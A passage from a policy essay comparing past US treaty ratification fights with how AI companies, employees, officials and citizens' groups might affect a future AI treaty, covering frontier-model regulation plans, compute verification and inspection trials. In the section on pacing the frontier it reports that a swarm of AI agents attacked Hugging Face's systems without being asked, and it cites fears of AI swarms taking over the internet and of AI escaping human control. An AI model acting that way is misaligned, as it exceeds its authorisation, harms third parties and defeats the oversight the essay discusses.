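The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the trade body of the large drug companies, accepted declarations and challenge investigations but opposed the other visits. Its representatives set out this position in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, August 2000), an article they wrote with members of the Federation of American Scientists, who thought those visits essential.

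PhRMA and two other trade bodies, for biotechnology and animal medicines, called the visits "low-threshold challenge inspections" that would endanger companies' research without serving the treaty. Brown (2021), in *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol*, quotes their statement. The companies had three main worries:

- an inspector might learn trade secrets, and one strain of bacteria could represent a large part of a company's investment;
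- the public might take a visit as a sign that a company was making weapons;
- new rules would add to the cost of medicines, a concern that appears in a 1998 PhRMA paper quoted in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*.

They had become warier because the State Department mishandled a 1994 visit to a Pfizer plant in Indiana by Russian officials, who came under an agreement with the United States and Britain.

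Biological production was also technically harder to verify than chemical production. Inspectors at a chemical plant can compare the quantities it buys, makes and sells. But Brown, a Commerce Department official, pointed out that an *E. coli* bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can divide every 15 minutes. With enough food, one cell could double 40 times in ten hours and become about a gram of bacteria (2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion cells), so an inspector would learn very little from finding no material missing.

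Seachrist describes a letter in which companies offered "extensive declaration" of their activities and challenge inspections. In the joint article, PhRMA and the scientists asked for a US law that would let plant managers, instead of government officials, decide what visitors could see. Companies would also approve any declaration about their own plants and comment on proposed inspectors. They said such a law would "promote further industry support for the protocol."

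These demands resembled the protections that chemical makers had won before they accepted inspection. But the chemical companies had run trial inspections while diplomats were still writing the chemical weapons treaty. A group of drug and biotechnology experts designed similar trials for CSIS, a Washington think tank, only after the protocol had failed.

### Whether industry or officials sank the protocol

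Donald Mahley, the chief US negotiator, denied that drug companies had decided the matter. In the U.S. State Department's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he said every agency had taken part in the assessment. He argued that the protocol would not help catch cheats and would endanger national security and confidential business information.

That last reason was the industry's own complaint. Mahley also said the United States had no great difficulty with challenge investigations in principle, which was close to PhRMA's position. He added that it had insisted on certain terms since 1995 because it could not hope to ratify the protocol without them. Companies that can persuade a third of the Senate can therefore influence a treaty long before senators see it.

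Officials had their own reasons to oppose inspections. The Defense Department and the CIA were conducting secret research on defenses against biological weapons and did not want inspectors near it. US negotiators had objected for years to the rules for declaring such work. A trial visit to a government-owned plant also gave officials grounds for doubt. Brown reports that the visitors learned only limited proprietary information, which should have reassured companies, but could hardly establish that no weapons work was going on. They also became more suspicious of the rooms they could not enter.

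The industry's demands made this problem worse. Giving companies more control over access reduced what inspectors could discover, and officials then cited the weak inspections as a reason to reject the protocol.

The change of president in January 2001 may have mattered too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons in Clinton's White House, wrote that his administration would have "embraced" the protocol. Colin Powell, George W. Bush's secretary of state, said Clinton's administration would probably have rejected it. Harris knew Clinton's policy firsthand but was also defending her own work.

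Tucker's *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification* reports, however, that in December 2009 the Obama administration declined to reopen the talks on the grounds that a binding protocol "would not achieve meaningful verification". Doubts about inspection had evidently persisted after Bush left office. The drug companies helped to weaken the protocol and gave officials one of their arguments against it, but the officials would probably have rejected the protocol anyway.

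Critics thought the officials had judged badly. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision "a huge mistake". James Leonard, a former US disarmament ambassador, told a House subcommittee that the protocol was clearly imperfect but would still improve American security, according to the introduction to Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*.

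### The National Rifle Association and the Arms Trade Treaty

The drug companies opposed one part of a protocol that affected their plants, while the National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest American gun owners' lobby, opposed the whole Arms Trade Treaty, although it does not regulate who can own a gun. The treaty covers international transfers of conventional arms, from tanks and warships to rifles. A government must refuse an export if it knows the weapons would be used for genocide or attacks on civilians, and it must assess the risk of other serious abuses.

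In July 2012 Wayne LaPierre, the NRA's leader, told delegates at the United Nations that his members would fight any treaty that included civilian firearms. On July 26, 51 senators told Obama in a letter that they would oppose a treaty that restricted Americans' gun rights. The next day the talks ended without agreement after the United States asked for more time. Some campaigners blamed the coming presidential election, but Russia and other countries also wanted a delay.

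Opposition in the Senate hardly changed over the following year:

| Date | Action by senators |
|---|---|
| July 2012 | 51 sign a letter against a treaty restricting gun rights |
| March 2013 | 53 vote for a budget amendment against joining the treaty, and 46 vote against it |
| October 2013 | 50 sign a letter opposing ratification |

The March vote had no legal force, but eight Democrats joined the Republicans. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty ten days later by 154 votes to 3, and Secretary of State John Kerry signed it in September. Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, helped lead the October letter.

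Supporters replied that the treaty did not cover gun ownership inside the United States. Its preamble reaffirms each country's right to regulate weapons within its territory and recognizes lawful ownership for sport and recreation. Before the final negotiations, a center of the American Bar Association concluded that the draft was consistent with the Second Amendment right to bear arms. The United States already had stricter export controls than most countries.

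The NRA's most specific worry was that the treaty encourages governments to record the end users of the weapons they transfer. Gun owners feared that this would lead to a register of Americans who bought imported firearms. But the treaty does not require these records, and an end user can be an importing company. Another objection, in the October letter, was that three-quarters of the members could amend the treaty after six years, but an amendment binds only the countries that accept it.

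The supporters were right about the law, though the treaty could have indirectly affected some American buyers if a foreign government had refused to export guns to the United States. Their explanation did little to reassure people who distrusted the United Nations. The NRA claimed about five million members and graded candidates on their voting records, so a senator who accepted the legal argument could still lose votes by supporting the treaty. The human rights and aid groups that campaigned for the treaty had no comparable influence over voters in rural states.

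Obama sent the treaty to the Senate in December 2016, a few weeks before he left office, and it never came to a vote. On April 26, 2019, President Trump told the NRA's annual meeting in Indianapolis that he was withdrawing American support, and on stage he signed a request for the Senate to return the treaty. In July his government notified the United Nations that the United States did not intend to join.

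### Oil companies, veterans and two treaties outside arms control

The Law of the Sea Convention sets rules for shipping, fishing and the use of the seabed. In 2012 it had the same kinds of business and military support that had helped the Chemical Weapons Convention. The oil industry and the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wanted secure legal rights to drill far offshore. Six four-star officers testified for it on a single day, and five Republican former secretaries of state endorsed it in a newspaper article.

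Opponents said the Law of the Sea Convention would put American resources under the control of an international body. Oil companies drilling more than 200 nautical miles from shore would owe payments that began in a well site's sixth year of production and rose to 7 percent of its output. The companies were willing to make these payments, but some senators still objected to them on principle. Donald Rumsfeld testified against the treaty, and the Heritage Foundation's lobbying arm campaigned against it.

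Kerry, then chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, had promised not to hold a vote before the November election, which gave opponents time to collect commitments. On July 16 Rob Portman of Ohio and Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire announced their opposition, bringing the number of declared opponents to 34, enough to defeat the treaty. Kerry did not bring it to a vote.

The disabilities convention got further. It called for other countries to protect disabled people much as American law already did, so supporters presented it as a way to help disabled Americans, including wounded veterans, who traveled or worked abroad. More than twenty veterans' groups backed it. Bob Dole, whose endorsement had helped the chemical treaty in 1997, came to the Senate floor in a wheelchair for the vote on December 4, 2012. The Senate voted 61 to 38 in favor, five votes short of the 66 needed.

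Home-schooling parents had led the campaign against the convention. Their main organization warned that a clause about the best interests of disabled children would let officials overrule parents. The resolution of ratification specified that the convention would not change American law, but this did not satisfy the campaigners. In September, 36 Republican senators had promised to oppose considering any treaty between the election and the new Congress. Jerry Moran of Kansas, Dole's home state, had announced his support for the convention in May but voted against it.

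In 1997, Dole had led the party only a year earlier, but by 2012 he had been out of office for 16 years. Veterans' groups' authority on disabled soldiers did not enable them to reassure parents about home schooling.

### What the defeats have in common

Opponents of four of these agreements secured the votes of more than a third of senators before supporters could make their case to the Senate. Kyl gathered his votes privately, while opponents of the other three agreements used public letters and declarations. A public promise is harder to break, because a senator who changes sides needs political cover for both the vote and the broken promise. In 1997, by contrast, many Republicans were still undecided when debate on the Chemical Weapons Convention began.

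Endorsements also failed when they did not address the opponents' main objection. Oil companies could say that the Law of the Sea treaty was good for business, but its critics worried about sovereignty. The test ban's supporters did address their opponents' main concern, warhead reliability, but experts of equal rank disagreed with them. An undecided senator could therefore find a respectable authority for either vote, which gave party loyalty more influence.

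Organized minorities again mattered more than favorable polls, because gun owners and home-schooling parents could punish a senator in a primary election.

The successful treaties also had opponents, but the presidents who backed them had time to offer doubtful senators concessions. Clinton never negotiated such concessions over the test ban. Concessions do not always work, as the disabilities convention shows. The biological weapons protocol fits the pattern least well, since the executive branch rejected it without consulting the Senate.

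The number of seats each party held also mattered. Two years after New START won 13 Republican votes, the Senate had fewer Democrats, and the disabilities convention needed 13 Republican votes to pass but got eight.

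## What AI developers, former officials and citizens' groups have asked for

By early December 2026 no president had sent the Senate a treaty on artificial intelligence. The nearest candidate was a Council of Europe convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which the United States signed in September 2024. Joe Biden left office four months later without submitting it, and Donald Trump had not submitted it either. The convention would not limit how capable AI models become or provide for inspections of companies.

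Companies, former officials and citizens' groups have taken positions on proposals rather than a treaty text, which makes support easier to give. When the Chemical Manufacturers Association endorsed the Chemical Weapons Convention, its members knew which plants would have to report and roughly what an inspection would cost. An AI company that calls for an international agreement cannot yet know what it would have to give up, and it can still withdraw its support once the details are known.

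### Three plans for regulating frontier models

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, each published a plan for regulating those models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind released their plans within about five weeks of one another. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the three plans.

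In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* mandatory outside testing for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release on those grounds alone, with safeguards against political favoritism. Amodei based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration because it can ground unsafe aircraft.

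Axios describes this as a federal agency that could block a release from its first day. Amodei was more flexible about the testing, which he would leave to either an agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and promised substantial money to support it.

Hassabis preferred a regulator like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. Companies would pay for a standards body under federal oversight and submit models to it, voluntarily at first. Its reviews could later become a condition of selling a model. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive praised the idea.

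Altman's model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world. He wanted a US-led forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. In June, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

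| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Aviation regulator | Stockbrokers' standards body | Nuclear inspection agency |
| Main power | Government can block a release | Voluntary reviews, possibly mandatory later | Certification, backed by access to models and markets |
| Probable legal basis | Act of Congress | None at first, then an act of Congress | Executive agreement for a forum; a treaty for binding limits or inspections |

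Only Altman's plan would be likely to need a treaty, and only in its stronger form. Governments could use an executive agreement to set up a forum for discussing standards. But the nuclear agency Altman cited was created by a treaty, which the Senate approved in 1957. If an AI agency could send foreign inspectors into American data centers or limit what the US military may build, senators would almost certainly insist on a vote, as they have for other limits on US forces.

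Amodei's June essay also proposed that democracies form a coalition to share advanced chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and coordinate safety rules. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards. A proposal from the same month for the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, also left China out.

The coalition would pressure outsiders much as the Chemical Weapons Convention did by restricting trade with non-members. Most of the plan would not need the Senate's consent, because presidents can already control chip exports and coordinate testing with allies. The exception is Amodei's call for members to defend one another, since the United States has made its main defense alliances, including NATO, by treaty.

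### How far companies could slow down without China

By September Amodei wanted more than testing, and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

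He proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would help them because some of this coordination might otherwise be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

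The essay appeared on the morning of September 12. An hour later Musk, who had not joined earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed early that afternoon, and Hassabis said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). None of them said how much of a slowdown would be enough.

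The third step matters more than its place on the list suggests. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, since a longer delay would let Chinese developers overtake them. He also thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. If the American lead is shorter than that, companies cannot gain the time he wants without China's cooperation.

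In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for Congress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It had five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over the design of its successors, and rules on the overall pace of development. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wanted to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips, and he praised the White House for arranging a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents.

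Those two aims conflict, because China would probably ask for access to chips in return for limits on its models. A hotline avoids the problem because neither side has to give up anything it values. It is so far the only agreement with China that Amodei has been able to cite, and it does not require the Senate's consent.

Critics doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily and said the proposal was otherwise "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that competition was making AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

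Sacks's test is fair, and Anthropic has met part of it. By November, outside evaluators had begun working inside the company. Their presence exposes Anthropic to embarrassment and makes its promises easier to check, but does not by itself slow development. The company can also answer that slowing down alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as the shared view of the leading developers. A company could be expected to make this argument whether it sincerely wanted binding rules or only wanted to look responsible.

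### What the employees signed

Employees of several AI companies had made a more cautious request before Amodei's September essay. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, they published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, which could push the technology beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that society might need to buy time, but that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone and the tools for a coordinated slowdown did not yet exist.

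They asked Washington to back international work on technical and regulatory tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down immediately or mention a treaty. Research on such tools could begin without a treaty, but if governments later used the tools to enforce limits on each other's companies, they would need an agreement much like an arms control treaty.

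Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signers on the first day. The statement stayed open, and the number reached 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. On the first evening akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, an online copy of the signature list, counted 867 people who gave their names and 267 who did not. The copy also gave the signers' main employers:

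| Employer | Signers on July 28 | Share | Position of the company or its leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | The company endorsed the statement and Amodei signed it |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | The company publicly supported it |
| Google | 191 | 17% | No company statement by July 29 |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Mark Zuckerberg criticized this way of thinking the same day |
| Others | 18 | 2% | – |

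Three-quarters of the signers worked for Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Meta employ far more people than either, so their signers were a small fraction of their staff. But some were senior, including Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Zhao's signature is more informative than Amodei's because Zhao took a position that the head of his own company opposed.

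The two company endorsements differed. Both appear in Chinese translation in *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Anthropic simply supported the petition that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. OpenAI wrote that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would have to control the pace. It hoped to join other laboratories and the open-source community in a US-led effort to develop the means of doing so, but did not say when anyone should use them.

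The employees who signed the statement wanted different things, but its demands were small enough that all of them could sign it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had spoken to many signers and said "they don't want a pause." But Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented on the statement that the world had to coordinate to slow down the race in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of a smaller company, Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

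At least two signers had recently worked on AI policy in the White House, Ben Buchanan as an adviser to Biden and Dean Ball under Trump. Having signers from both administrations might reassure a senator. But Buchanan signed as a consultant to Anthropic and Ball as an OpenAI employee, so they lack the independence that made retired generals useful in 1997.

### Open-weight developers and the closed laboratories

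AI developers are most divided over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their best models but keep the parameters secret, so they can cut off a customer who misuses a model or withdraw the model altogether. A developer that has released the parameters can do neither, so any international limit that depends on recalling dangerous models would be hardest on open-weight developers.

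Four days before the employees' statement, Microsoft organized a letter defending open-weight models. According to Willison, 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and the start-up investor Y Combinator. They argued that closed models can also fail or leak, and that outsiders cannot see when it happens. They also argued that relying on a few closed models would give a few suppliers control of critical technology, while open models let many researchers look for weaknesses. The signers also defended distillation, which is training one model on the output of another.

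Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it replied that it had never called for a ban on open-weight models but wanted the government to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. American officials accuse Chinese companies of using the technique to copy American models cheaply.

OpenAI's position is harder to classify, since it agrees with Anthropic more on distillation than on open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* puts the two companies on the same side because both have warned officials about the risks of powerful open-weight models and about distillation. But OpenAI has released its own open-weight model and later signed Microsoft's letter. It told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to evaluate new models.

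Zuckerberg objected to the outlook behind the employees' statement, writing on the day it appeared that predictions of doom and centralized control of AI were the greater danger, 虎嗅网 reported. Others suspected that the leading companies wanted to change the rules because competitors were catching up.

Each side's argument serves its commercial interests. Rules on open-weight models would hurt competitors of Anthropic and OpenAI, while Nvidia, which sells chips, benefits from having as many developers as possible. The closed laboratories also have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification process, while most start-ups and open-source developers do not. Steve Forbes complained in 1997 that large chemical companies had the same kind of advantage. The chemical industry could answer that its association for smaller manufacturers also supported the treaty, but no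 comparable group of small AI developers has endorsed international limits.

### State laws and election money

OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about how strict American law should be. Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the results, and that let the state attorney general seek penalties in court. Weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions, according to Axios. Anthropic had earlier supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that required developers to disclose their safety practices.

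This disagreement is a better guide to the companies' views than their statements about a world body, because companies that endorse a state bill know what its text would require of them. OpenAI has called for an international organization with the power to slow the entire industry, yet it preferred the Massachusetts bill that would require less of OpenAI. It may believe, as many in the industry do, that states are the wrong place for such rules. It has not yet faced a federal or international text specific enough to test that explanation.

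People in the industry have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes having different AI rules in each state, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, which Anthropic supported.

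In February 2026, Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The same month, The New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. On these early figures, opponents of strict state rules had at least eight times as much money as Public First Action.

Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, started Public First. They make the campaign for regulation visibly bipartisan, but Anthropic's funding lets opponents dismiss them as the company's spokesmen. Amodei also thanked Carson for comments on a draft of his June essay.

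None of this money went to a campaign for or against a treaty, but candidates who won with the help of either group's advertisements may be more receptive to that group's views.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six executives, some from companies on opposite sides of these disputes, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, and Brockman signed for OpenAI.

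Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

- internal controls that watch what models can do and how they behave during training and use, including whether they break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
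- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The companies will meet regularly to write common standards, and the government may eventually turn the measures into law. On December 3 the White House said the six companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported.

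Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Meta and Nvidia could join because the accord does not limit the pace of development, restrict open-weight models or involve another country. Their signatures are therefore little evidence of whether they would accept a treaty with such terms.

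The audits could still make a treaty easier. During negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies learned from trial inspections what outsiders needed to see and how to protect trade secrets. Outside audits at six AI companies could provide similar experience. But the companies choose the auditors and will help write the standards, so a foreign government would have little reason to trust the results.

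The companies have also contributed to the government's testing plans. In June Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary system under which agencies could review powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic read a draft and sent edits, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026). The administration announced in August that the framework was complete but did not disclose its contents.

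Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, complained that the administration was improvising. In June it had used export controls to force Anthropic to take two models offline, and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its own. The senators wanted to know what standards officials applied and how a company could appeal. They were concerned about safety, but also feared that unpredictable rules would drive customers to Chinese models.

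### Retired officers, churches and unions

The broadest appeal from outside the industry is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This goes much further than *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signers asked only for the means to slow down.

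The best-known military signer was Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had supported New START in 2010 as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other signers included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and two prominent conservatives, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Few arms control campaigns have attracted people with such different politics. Bannon and Beck are closer to Republican primary voters than Henry Kissinger or Colin Powell was in 2010.

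Mullen's endorsement carries less weight on this subject than it did on nuclear arms. The former commanders who backed New START had been in charge of the weapons it limited, but retired officers have no comparable experience with superintelligent AI. An officer can speak with authority about whether the armed forces could do without a given system, or whether monitors could catch a foreign military cheating, but the statement addresses neither question.

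Religious leaders have been more specific about a treaty than companies have. In his message for the World Day of Peace on January 1, 2024, Pope Francis asked governments to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the 2025 statement. Francis was mainly concerned with human dignity, weapons and inequality, so a treaty that only slowed research at a few companies would meet just part of his request.

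Labor unions have focused on jobs and workplace surveillance. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, opposed a 2025 proposal in Congress to block state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. Unions have members in every state and experience in reaching them, but an agreement with China on frontier models would do little for a worker whose employer is replacing staff with existing software.

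### What the public has told pollsters

The Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults with its statement. The survey found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. The 64 percent figure combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban, and an organization campaigning for a prohibition paid for the poll.

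The question was also about whether anyone should build such systems, not about an agreement with other countries. In the 1950s Gallup found far more support for a halt to nuclear tests when its question included a halt by other countries. Support for limits on AI might likewise rise if pollsters specified that China would have to obey them, or fall if they mentioned foreign inspectors in American data centers.

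### The lawsuit against the developers

Some citizens' groups have gone to court rather than wait for legislation. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's AI business. According to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices.

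If the suit succeeded, it could not bind Chinese developers, so it would produce the one-sided halt that the companies say they cannot accept. That prospect might make them more eager for an agreement that covers everyone. But the plaintiffs rely on company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, and executives who see those warnings quoted in court may be less willing to repeat them to a Senate committee.

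## How AI developers could help or sink a treaty in the Senate

Suppose a president signed a treaty limiting large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Each member country would bar its companies from using more than a set amount of computing power to train any one model, and inspectors would visit data centers to check. Researchers have drafted agreements of this kind, but no government has signed one. Any forecast of how the Senate would treat such a treaty therefore has to be inferred from earlier ratification campaigns and from what AI companies have said and done so far.

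The Chemical Weapons Convention is a popular model for such a treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends it because chemical plants, like data centers, have legitimate uses that inspectors may struggle to tell apart from dangerous ones. The two industries differ much more in their political positions.

### Chemical makers and AI developers compared

| | Chemical makers in 1997 | AI developers in 2026 |
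|---|---|---|
| What the treaty would limit | Weapons they no longer made | The models they are building to sell |
| Unity | Main trade bodies in favor | Companies divided over pacing and open-weight models |
| Inspection rules | Helped write them and ran seven trials | No agreed rules, though outside evaluators work inside Anthropic |
| Loss if the United States stays out | Some chemical trade | Probably little, unless other countries close their markets |
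| Foreign rivals | Mostly in countries that were joining | Mostly in China, which has not agreed to limits |

Chemical companies could support a ban on chemical weapons without giving up any business, whereas a limit on training runs would restrict the work that AI developers' investors are paying for. Axios reported in July that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so a treaty that delayed new models could hurt many voters' savings. Senators faced no comparable risk in 1997, when compliance would have cost most chemical companies very little.

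A narrower treaty would be easier for developers to endorse. At the United Nations Security Council on September 23, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Developers have no lawful market for helping to build such weapons, so a treaty against it would cost them about as little as the chemical ban cost the CMA's members. But such a treaty would do nothing about a developer losing control of its own models, which is one of the main reasons Amodei gives for slowing down.

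A time limit might also make a broader treaty easier to accept. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START I as perhaps the closest precedent. It was to run for 15 years, and either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Under similar terms, a developer could tell shareholders that its next model was delayed rather than banned. But senators might worry that a country with its chips ready could give notice and begin a huge training run six months later.

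Developers would find it harder to reassure senators about foreign rivals. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments will probably accept prolonged restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are doing the same. At the Security Council, China's ambassador urged countries to promote open-source models and warned them against forming a technological clique. American developers could tell senators how many chips a large training run needs and whether monitors would be likely to notice one, but not whether a secret Chinese run was under way.

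### Testimony and trial inspections

Companies are most useful to a treaty when opponents claim to speak for them. In the week before the 1997 vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Jesse Helms gave his Republican colleagues a huge stack of forms that he said chemical plants would have to fill out. Krepon and colleagues report that industry representatives then showed senators the short forms they had helped to design. In the Congressional Record, a Massachusetts senator remarked on the oddity of "nonindustry people shouting industry concern" about a treaty that the industry wanted.

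Such testimony persuades only people willing to hear it. In July 1996, aides to Helms and Trent Lott lectured industry representatives for an hour, telling them that the treaty would wreak havoc on their own businesses.

AI developers could not yet give equally specific testimony, because nobody has settled what inspectors would do in a data center. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concentrates on training that needs very large numbers of specialized chips, since checking it looks relatively manageable. How often inspectors would have to check depends on how quickly a company could break the limit. Take a limit of 10²⁷ calculations and a data center with 100,000 chips, each able to make 10¹⁵ calculations a second and working at 40 percent of capacity. (These numbers are illustrative.)

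10²⁷ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 289 days

With a million such chips, the company would reach the limit in 29 days. An inspector who came once a year could easily miss the whole run, so the treaty would probably need permanent meters or records that the company could not alter. Most chemical companies had agreed to file a yearly form and accept a 1 percent chance of a visit. AI developers would have to tell senators that they could accept nearly constant monitoring.

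AI developers could run trials in their own data centers to test whether inspectors can catch violations without learning the developers' secrets. A developer might start either a permitted or a forbidden training run, without telling a team of mock inspectors which, and ask them to identify it. The team would also write down everything it had learned about the model. After enough trials, senators would know how often inspectors caught a violation and how many secrets they learned. These trials would be more convincing than the Chemical Manufacturers Association's own only if a government laboratory chose the runs and published the failures.

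Protecting secrets during inspections would probably be the most difficult issue. A spy who copies a model's parameters has the finished product, whereas one who learns a chemical company's temperatures and catalysts still has to build a plant. Data centers may also handle military work. The 2023 study warns that governments will reject monitoring that reveals too many industrial or state secrets. A developer could best answer senators by showing that inspectors can measure a training run without access to the parameters, or by admitting that they can't.

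Developers could get some experience before an AI treaty exists by working with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the chemical inspections. According to Tech Policy Press, the organization has 193 member countries and wants AI companies to work with it. In March 2026 it published a report on how AI affects the chemical treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that the organization also trains specialists and runs forums where members share good practice, so cooperation need not begin with inspections.

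### Whether chips and markets could replace trade penalties

Some AI proposals go further than the chemical treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft text, would allow only members to own or operate AI chips that, if unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence. Sam Altman's plan relies on access to models and markets.

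These penalties could press other countries to join but would put less pressure on the Senate. American companies design the leading AI chips and train most of the best models, so the treaty's other members would have few of either to withhold from the United States. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the machines that produce them, but Taiwan and the Netherlands both depend on American military protection and would be unlikely to cut off supplies.

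Foreign customers are a more plausible source of pressure. Treaty members could agree to stop buying AI services from companies in non-member countries. American developers would then lose sales if the Senate refused consent, which would give them the same motive to support ratification that chemical exporters had in 1997. But senators might resent the threat more than they feared it, and member governments would have to deprive their own businesses of the best models.

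A treaty on training runs would probably also lack the fixed deadline that the Senate faced in 1997. It would achieve little without both the United States and China, so negotiators would probably require both to ratify before it took effect. The White House would then have no date after which American companies would begin to lose business.

### Lobbying and election money

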